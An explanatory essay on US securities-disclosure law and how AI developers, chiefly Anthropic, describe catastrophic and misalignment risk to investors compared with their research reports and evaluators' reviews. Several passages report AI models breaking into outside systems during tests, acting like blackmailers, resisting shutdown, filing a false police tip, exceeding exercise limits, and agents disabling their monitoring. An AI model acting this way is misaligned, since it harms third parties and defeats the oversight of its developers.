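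Companies outside the safe harbor can rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which is older and was developed by judges. Under it, a forecast surrounded by specific warnings is not misleading enough to matter to a reasonable investor. In a 1993 case, a federal appeals court rejected claims by buyers of bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus included a stated belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also included a long explanation of why it might not.

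Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the doctrine is open to private companies as well as public ones. OpenAI can therefore use it when raising money from investors. The exact standards differ between federal appeals courts, and a company generally also has to show that it did not intend to deceive. The doctrine doesn't protect a false statement about something that has already happened.

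### What leaving something out of a prospectus can cost

Section 11 of the Securities Act (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) makes a prospectus far riskier for a company than an earnings call. Buyers can sue even over an honest mistake if the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. In the first year or so, they don't have to show that they relied on the prospectus.

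Directors, signing officers and underwriters can use the defense of reasonable care only if they prove that they investigated as a prudent person managing their own property would, and that they had reasonable grounds to believe the prospectus. The company itself cannot use this defense.

Take a developer that sells 980 million shares at $83, as Anthropic did in its first sale. The rest of this example is invented. Before the sale, one of the developer's AI agents had broken into a hospital's computers, and the company left this out of its prospectus. A newspaper reveals the incident six months later. When buyers sue, the shares are worth $60. The most they can claim is:

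$83 − $60 = $23 a share

$23 × 980 million shares = $22.5 billion

The formula does not compensate every buyer for everything they lost, because it ignores any amount paid above the offering price:

| What the buyer did | Loss or gain per share | Most the buyer can recover per share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $83 and still holds the shares | $23 loss | $23 |
| Paid $111.50 when trading opened and still holds the shares | $51.50 loss | $23 |
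| Paid $83 and sold at $97 before the news | $14 gain | Nothing |
| Paid $83, sued, and sold at $75 before the judgment | $8 loss | $8 |

The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall in its share price. If $9 of the $23 fall came from a general slump in AI shares, the maximum drops to $13.7 billion. But the company bears the burden of proof, so the difficulty of separating causes, discussed in the last section, would now work against it.

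Suppose investors would have paid $75 a share if the prospectus had described the incident. Leaving it out brought in an extra $8 a share, or $7.8 billion. If the company had to pay the full $22.5 billion whenever the incident came out, staying silent would lose it money on average once the chance of exposure exceeded about 35% ($8 divided by $23). However, companies usually settle these cases for a small fraction of the maximum. If this company could settle for a tenth, or about $2.3 billion, it would profit from the omission even if exposure were certain.

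That calculation leaves out the people who approve the prospectus. An outside director gains very little from the extra $7.8 billion but can be sued. So can each bank, which can be liable for up to the total price of the shares it sold. Directors and banks therefore have good reason to ask management what it has omitted. Their risk of liability probably does more to encourage disclosure than the company's own interest does.

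Section 11 still has gaps. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic that means November 2029 at the latest, so section 11 gives it no reason to disclose a danger it expects to remain hidden until the 2030s. The Supreme Court also held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must trace their shares to the faulty prospectus, which becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell shares that were never part of the offering.

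Damages under section 11 also depend on the share price. If the break-in had harmed thousands of patients but barely moved the share price, buyers would have almost nothing to claim. The patients could sue under other laws, but those laws would not require the company to tell investors about the risk beforehand.

### Why lists of risks grow

Shareholders may sue for billions of dollars if a company omits a serious risk from its prospectus, but they have nothing to sue over if it includes a risk that never materializes. The safe harbor gives listed companies a similar reason to disclose more risks, because each extra warning raises the chance that they have named whatever eventually goes wrong.

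Judges seem to reward long lists of risks, although Congress wanted warnings to be specific and limited to important factors. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. When judges found warnings inadequate, the most common reason was that the company had omitted a material risk. A judge who dismissed a case against Motorola noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. In another case, the winning company had used warnings almost identical to ones an appeals court had already approved.

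In the sample, judges were 7.6% less likely to find warnings inadequate at the third quartile of length than at the first. The same shift from more specific to less specific warnings went with a 13.7% lower probability. Vague warnings probably do well because they cover more outcomes. For example, "our systems could behave unexpectedly" covers far more accidents than "our agent could delete a customer's files." But these are correlations, and companies with long, vague warnings may also write better warnings in ways the study did not measure.

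The SEC's own reviewers also encourage companies to list more risks. In a random sample of 200 letters commenting on risk factors, they asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times. They often asked for more specific language, but companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were slightly less likely to receive a letter.

Liability law therefore counteracts some of the market's pressure to stay silent. If an executive would rather not mention loss of control over an AI system, lawyers will say that the prospectus has to mention it. But those lawyers have little reason to distinguish it from routine risks such as earthquakes and exchange rates. A developer whose leaders worry a great deal about loss of control can publish the same list of risks as one whose leaders never think about it, and investors will have trouble telling the two developers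 apart.

### When a warning gives no protection

A long list of risks doesn't always protect a company from liability. Courts have considered three situations that matter for a developer whose staff are privately alarmed. Suppose its safety researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 20% in an internal survey that investors don't know about.

A company could warn that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google's staff discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let shareholders sue, because describing a risk as purely hypothetical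 can mislead investors once it has materialized. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook, now Meta. The company had warned that outsiders' misuse of user data could damage its business, although it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered when it issued the warning, but the court let the case proceed. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and then dismissed it without ruling. The 2023 decision still binds federal trial courts in California and Washington state, where all the leading American developers except SpaceX have their headquarters.

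Lawyers who defend companies object that this turns a warning into an admission. Bloomberg Law's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* argues that the SEC's rule asks for factors that make an investment "speculative or risky," and that readers should take these as possibilities rather than history. Some lawyers now suggest opening the risk factors section with a statement that it contains opinions about the future and asserts nothing about past events. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the Ninth Circuit.

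The researchers' 20% is an estimate of what might happen, so a developer can still write that AI "could" cause a catastrophe without implying anything false about the past. But if the researchers chose 20% partly because a model had disabled its own monitoring during a test, a warning that models "could" evade monitoring would have the same flaw as Alphabet's. The developer could easily fix the warning by adding that this has already happened, but the market is most likely to punish that kind of verifiable bad news.

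An opinion can also mislead. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its prospectus that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion, such as contrary advice from its own lawyers, that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

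Suppose the developer in the example writes, "We believe the risk of catastrophe from our models is very low." If its chief executive privately agrees with the researchers' 20%, the statement is false, and a dated email could prove it. If the chief executive sincerely disagrees with them, leaving out the survey might still mislead readers, who would assume that the company's own experts shared its view. Leaving out the doubts of one researcher among hundreds probably would not mislead them. The Supreme Court gave the similar example of a single junior lawyer whose doubts six senior colleagues had rejected.

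The developer might avoid the subject. Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulfur fuel oil at its terminals and did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for that oil. When it later announced that it had lost storage business, its shares fell about 41%. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of the fraud rule that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. Investors can sue under that part only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

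*Macquarie* makes silence safer in an annual report than in a prospectus, because section 11 expressly covers the omission of required facts. A developer that says nothing about catastrophe after it goes public may be safe from shareholder suits, though not from SEC enforcement. But few AI developers can stay completely silent. If a developer publishes safety reports and tells customers that its models are trustworthy, a lawyer can argue that omitting the survey made those statements misleading.

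In all these cases investors must also show that the hidden fact was material. Under the fraud rule they must prove that hiding it cost them money, while under section 11 the company has to prove that something else caused the loss. A 20% chance of losing everything sounds material, but the developer could answer that its employees had posted similar estimates for years, so investors already knew. And if the survey leaked and the share price did not move, shareholders would have no losses to recover. If investors ignore estimates of extinction, as the evidence on share prices tends to suggest, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers little reason to disclose them.

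### Do the rules change what companies say?

The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001), which studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies in the years around 1995. After the safe harbor became law, more of them forecast earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies with a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the law had caused it, though the technology boom of the late 1990s might also have encouraged forecasts. Forecasts did not become less accurate or more optimistic.

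According to Stanford Business School (1998), which described an earlier version of the study, the increase came mainly from good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. Managers with bad news about the distant future did not become noticeably more forthcoming. An AI developer that behaved the same way would talk freely about curing diseases in ten years and admit that this quarter's sales were weak, but say little about where its technology might go wrong in the long run.

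SEC staff, however, reported to the president soon after the Act passed that companies had been reluctant to give significantly more forecasts than before. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) linked greater disclosure to higher litigation costs after the Act and suggested that the law may even have discouraged companies from disclosing.

Companies seem to become more guarded after being sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, followed companies through 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies disclosed less afterward, even though most such suits accuse managers of failing to tell investors something. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation encourages companies to cut back on statements they could later be held accountable for. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and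 changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure fell but questioned how to interpret the finding, because a company whose shares have just collapsed may also have new managers or a business that has become harder to predict.

Yet reducing the threat of lawsuits doesn't always make companies disclose more. The American Accounting Association described research on court decisions that made shareholder suits harder to bring. After one of these decisions, companies with more of their shares trading on foreign exchanges cut back more on forecasts. Johnson and colleagues found the opposite after 1995.

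The findings may conflict because managers fear two kinds of lawsuit. Robinson, Skinner and Wang explain that managers disclose more when they fear a suit over an omission and less when they fear a suit over an inaccurate statement. The 1995 safe harbor mainly reduced the risk of being sued over a forecast that proved wrong, so companies made more forecasts. Decisions that blocked lawsuits of every kind also reduced the risk of being sued for failing to warn, so companies had less reason to speak. If that is right, a reform to make AI developers more candid should protect them from suits over forecasts that prove wrong, but not from suits over failing to warn.

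All this research concerns forecasts of sales and earnings, which investors can soon check against the company's accounts. Nobody has shown that the same laws affect what companies say about harm to the public.

### Speaking while selling shares

Lawyers restrict an executive's public statements most tightly around a share sale. Before a company files for its initial public offering, US law forbids it to offer the shares to the general public, and the SEC has long treated publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After the filing, executives can promote the shares in person, but most written offers must take the form of a prospectus. By custom, companies also stay quiet for the first 25 days of trading, which for Anthropic means until mid-December 2026.

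A company that breaks these rules, known as the gun-jumping rules, may have to buy its shares back. Under section 12 of the Securities Act, buyers can return the shares for the price they paid plus interest if they sue within a year. Google faced this risk in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its listing. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy back shares.

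A company can still release the ordinary factual information it already gives customers. Until 30 days before filing, it can speak more freely as long as it doesn't mention the offering. It can also sound out large professional investors in private. If the company is not yet public, however, the exception for ordinary business information does not cover forecasts. An essay about what AI may do in five years is closer to a forecast than to a product announcement.

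The rules exist to stop companies from promoting their shares, and critics of the industry have pointed out that a warning that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful the technology is. A careful lawyer might therefore advise against publishing the essay, however sincere it was. The public would then hear less from executives in the months when investors are deciding what the company is worth.

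The ban on informal promotion and the gap in the safe harbor together leave buyers without much of the information they want most. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that excluding initial public offerings from the safe harbor leads managers to make almost no public projections at that stage, which harms reasonable investors. There is a case for the exclusion, since buyers know little about a new company and its managers have the most to gain from exaggerating, but it discourages a developer from publishing a pessimistic forecast as much as an optimistic one.

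### The SEC's proposals

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants shorter lists of risks. He was a commissioner in 2005, when the agency began requiring risk factors in annual reports as well as prospectuses, and he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night." He called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (Atkins, 2026). In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long lists by requiring a summary of any that exceeded 15 pages, but many companies kept the long list and added the summary.

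Atkins suggested two remedies. The SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters and new legislation, so that the annual report would only have to cover risks specific to the company. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of publicized events likely to affect most companies.

It is unclear how either idea would apply to AI risks. A brewery could reasonably treat an AI catastrophe as a general hazard, like a war, but the risk is highly specific to a company that might cause one. A developer could still argue that new AI laws, or a widely reported accident at a rival, would affect most companies, and leave those risks out of its disclosures. Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes* criticizes Atkins for not explaining which risks "broadly apply."

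Critics also doubt that lists would get shorter. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure Reform*, points out that the SEC can protect companies only from claims under the securities laws, and their disclosures expose them to other claims too. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* relays the argument that companies may keep their exhaustive lists because they use them to defend against fraud claims. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) suggests that a separate list could work if investors can find it and trust that nothing important has disappeared from the filings. The D&O Diary (2026) finds some merit in protecting companies from lawsuits that follow any widely reported disaster, but notes that Atkins gave no details of how the safe harbor would work.

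As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed a rule based on either idea. It proposed an overhaul of disclosure rules on November 13, but those rules cover executive and director pay, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes.

A less noticed proposal from May could matter more to AI developers. It would excuse many companies from including risk factors in their annual and quarterly reports (WilmerHale 2026). The requirement would remain only for companies that have had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two consecutive years and have reported to the SEC for at least 60 months. Most of the exempt companies would be small, but the 60-month condition would also exempt Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion, until late 2031. SpaceX would be exempt until mid-2031,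 and OpenAI for five years after it lists. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would still have to include risk factors.

The exempt developers would probably not drop their risk factors entirely, because they would still need "meaningful cautionary statements" to protect their forecasts, but they could keep only the warnings related to those forecasts. A warning about chip shortages protects a revenue forecast much more than a warning about AI helping someone build a biological weapon does. After *Macquarie*, a company that omits the weapons warning faces little risk of liability to shareholders unless the omission makes something it has said misleading.

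Two other May proposals would change when companies speak. One would let companies report their results every six months instead of every three, so a manager could conceal a disappointing quarter for longer. The other would let a company use a short registration form for further share sales as soon as it has gone public, rather than after a year. It would also let many more listed companies communicate with investors before filing for a sale. Atkins has also asked his staff for significant reforms to the gun-jumping rules. Those reforms might let a chief executive warn of harm during an offering, but they would also make promotion easier.

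Atkins presents these changes as a way to reverse the long decline in the number of listed American companies. Opponents answer that companies stay private because private money has become easy to raise, and that weaker disclosure would make investors trust public markets less. The comment periods closed in July, and at the end of October opponents were still urging the SEC to withdraw the proposals. The recent AI listings don't suggest that disclosure rules were keeping developers from going public. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026 under the existing rules, in the two largest offerings ever.

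## What AI developers tell investors, compared with what they say elsewhere

If fear of investors makes a developer play down danger, its filings should be less alarming than its research posts, its executives' interviews and the findings of evaluators who have seen its internal documents. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it released a risk report, a prospectus and several accounts of its own accidents between August and November 2026, and its leaders had already publicly estimated the odds of catastrophe.

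### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is roughly 300 pages long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Facebook (now Meta), which went public in 2012.

The length of a company's risk list is a poor guide to how worried the company is, because the law rewards long lists. The second-longest list in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology not generally seen as a threat to civilization.

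The passage that drew the most attention is about extinction, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The sentence does not specify who at Anthropic has these concerns, how many people share them or how likely they think the outcome is.

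Anthropic also warned investors about its own operations, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If those models are misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, they could undermine that research, plant weaknesses in future models or operate outside the company's control. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

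Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Limited liability protects shareholders, so victims would bear most of the uninsured damage.

Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone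 develop chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic put these in the past tense. It therefore avoided Alphabet's mistake of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, which led to the Google+ lawsuit.

The financial warnings contain more numbers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $637 billion to computing, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Between 5% and 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. On revenue of about $33 billion, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion if it enforced its rules perfectly.

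That last disclosure is awkward for the company and auditors could check it, so an executive who feared investors' reaction would have wanted to leave it out. Under the earlier models of disclosure, such an executive would be expected to talk freely about extinction and keep verifiable bad news private. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the prospectus. The most likely reason is liability, since buyers can sue over a material fact that a prospectus omits but would struggle to prove that a vague sentence about extinction was false.

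### What its leaders, staff and evaluators say

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei was also counting misuse and conflict between countries, and a catastrophe on that scale could leave survivors.

Evan Hubinger's estimate, posted in September 2026, is about extinction itself. In the rest of the post, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to solve it. The closest warning on Mills's list is that AI capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test safety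 measures. An investor who read only that warning would learn that Anthropic's safety work might fall behind, but not that Hubinger thought the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sounds much calmer than either man. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment running through everything a model does. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

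The three estimates and the prospectus concern different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe for civilization from anyone's AI, with no deadline |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Low | Catastrophic harm from models that Anthropic had by mid-July 2026 |
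| Prospectus, October 2026 | None | "Sufficiently advanced" AI, whoever builds it |

A low risk today is compatible with a high one over a decade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 0.01% this year and doubles every year. Adding up ten years gives:

0.01% × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.01% × 1,023 ≈ 10%

Half of that risk falls in the tenth year. Someone who believed these numbers could honestly call the current models safe and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 at one in ten. So the risk report doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate. But most of Anthropic's value depends on profits from models it has not built yet, so its shareholders have more reason to care about that estimate than the report's.

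METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed only the internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

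Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most direct sign in any of these documents that what Anthropic knew privately was worse than what it published. Anthropic may have withheld the examples because they would show an attacker, or a model, how to avoid the monitoring. Either way, anyone who relied on the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

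Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The review, in which Anthropic's evaluator called the company's evidence inadequate, appeared on October 20, six days before the prospectus. Given that timing, Anthropic was probably not trying to keep bad news from investors.

Anthropic was less open about how far its AI is speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*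 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Both documents came out on November 5, ten days after the prospectus. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions makes sense, because competitors would want a method that speeds up AI research. But the redacted evidence might have alarmed investors or regulators, and outsiders can't tell whether that also influenced the decision to redact it.

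### Candid or played down?

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus an "unusually candid warning" and points out that no earlier company had gone so far in describing the end of humanity as a risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot." Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people believe.

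Anthropic's disclosure to investors seems both unusual and understated. Ordinary companies don't tell buyers of their shares that their technology might help end the human race. Yet Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic raised the subject briefly, only in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A company where one engineer had once voiced worry could have published the same sentence about "concerns" within the organization, whereas at Anthropic the people with those concerns include the chief executive and the head of alignment science.

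Mowshowitz also noticed a difference between the prospectus and what Amodei had written in September about slowing down. Amodei had written that the industry must slow the pace of AI improvement. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company but won't do the rest unless its rivals do too. The positions are consistent, because Amodei had not promised to slow down alone. But the public heard mainly that AI should slow down, while investors learned that Anthropic did not intend to let competitors take its sales.

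Anthropic also presents AI that improves AI differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz describes it as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, where Anthropic says the company will lose to its rivals without it. In its risk report, Anthropic treats the same process as a possible route to catastrophe and sets a warning threshold for it. Investors could read both documents, but most probably read only the prospectus.

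Anthropic's caution has a good defense. Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates were already famous, so leaving them out of the prospectus hid almost nothing. The safe harbor for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering, and lawyers would have had reason to ask how the company arrived at a figure such as 20%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." That legal risk would make a company careful with its wording regardless of its share price.

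Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains instead that the prospectus covers only the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills as a result. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about harm to everyone else. US securities law doesn't require one, so the omission isn't evidence that Anthropic feared investors.

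Investors heard early about public hostility to AI, a danger with an obvious effect on sales. In August, Anthropic's finance chief was meeting potential investors while the company prepared to list this hostility as a key risk factor, according to a CNBC report relayed by Gizmodo. People who dislike AI may refuse to buy it or may block new data centers, and investors can estimate the financial cost of both.

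### How long incidents took to come out

Anthropic had publicly disclosed all four break-ins before investors read about them in the prospectus. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have had internet access, found three incidents and described them publicly on July 30. The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company disclosed it on September 9.

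That fourth incident happened in January and stayed hidden for about seven months. Anthropic apparently didn't know about it for nearly all of that time, and told the public within weeks of finding out. In models of voluntary disclosure, a manager has bad news and decides when to release it, but the larger problem here was that nobody had looked.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as bad or worse. But a month later Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip about an unsolved murder that one of its models had submitted to the Philadelphia police on July 18. The company presumably thought the tip less serious than a break-in. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After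 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Sometimes another organization reports an incident before the developer does. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, three days before the prospectus. Anthropic could not have kept this incident quiet, so its decision to publish an analysis is weaker evidence about its candor than the January break-in is.

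OpenAI's failures divide in the same way. On September 30, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Hugging Face could disclose the incident whether or not OpenAI wanted to. By late October, ABC News had also reported OpenAI's own account of how its AI agents had disabled their monitoring. Few people outside OpenAI could have discovered that, so the company deserves more credit for disclosing it.

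How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on when it learned of the failure. If it learned in October and published that month, it was candid. If it learned in May and waited until an evaluator or a reporter was about to publish, it behaved much like the managers who warn of bad earnings two weeks before the quarterly report.

### What three studies of disclosure found

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covers the most companies. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "machine learning." The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the passages were generic.

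Companies can mention AI as a risk more often without being more candid. For 2024, 26% of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of them may face real threats from competitors or criminals who use AI, but others probably copied a paragraph that had become standard.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers more than SEC filings. It draws on 539 public documents, including annual reports, ethics principles and AI policies, from the world's 100 largest listed companies as of December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model and human reviewers checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 types of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

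The types of risk that companies acknowledged had little relation to how severe experts considered them. The correlation between acknowledgment and severity, as rated by 272 specialists in a separate survey, was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so there may be no correlation. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that developers might race each other at the expense of safety.

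Thirteen of those 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15%) acknowledged that it might be misaligned. With so few companies, one more acknowledgment would have raised the second figure to 23%, but the gap is too wide to be an accident. Companies have faced lawsuits and regulation over discrimination for years, but no court has yet ordered one to pay for misalignment.

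Anthropic was not in the sample because it had not yet gone public. It acknowledged misalignment, the concentration of power and the conflict between competition and safety in its prospectus. This supports Mills's view that Anthropic was unusually candid by the standards of large companies, although those standards are low.

*Whose Risks Count?* compared companies' warnings with what later went wrong. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after. They then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk:

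| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The test was lenient, because a general warning about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. Companies had disclosed the relevant type, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. To check whether companies simply list more technical risks whatever they are exposed to, the researchers shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents. Companies had disclosed 1% of the social harms in advance, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

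*Whose Risks Count?* attributes this to the legal standard, which requires companies to disclose what matters to investors and so excludes harms that cost the company nothing. A country usually can't sue over damage to its press, for example, the way a customer can sue over an injury from a faulty product. The researchers say they could not observe what the harms cost companies, so some companies may have left out harms that did threaten their profits.

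Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents that companies never covered fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely connect their warnings to actual incidents. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, and when they had already disclosed the type of risk, they mostly left that disclosure unchanged or revised it in general terms.

Silence about incidents may not protect the share price. The study cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already priced in the danger, or companies that disclose risks may be better at handling accidents.

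None of the three studies compares a company's public statements with its private beliefs, so they can show what companies leave out but not whether fear of investors was the reason.

### The other developers

*Whose Risks Count?* also gives separate figures for three of Anthropic's competitors:

| Company | System failures of a type it had already disclosed | Harms to society of a type it had already disclosed | Undisclosed incidents whose type it disclosed afterward |
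|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% | 19% |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk covered in Alphabet's filings from both before and after the incident. In the other, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a harm that matched no risk factor in either filing.

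In a 2025 podcast interview, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk of AI destroying humanity "actually pretty high," though he was optimistic that people would act to prevent it. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered a question about extinction with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Because Alphabet is so large and earns so much from advertising, its lawyers may not regard such views as important to its investors. That position is harder to defend for extinction than for a misleading image in a search result.

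Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. His signature did not commit the company to anything, whereas a sentence in its annual report would have carried legal weight.

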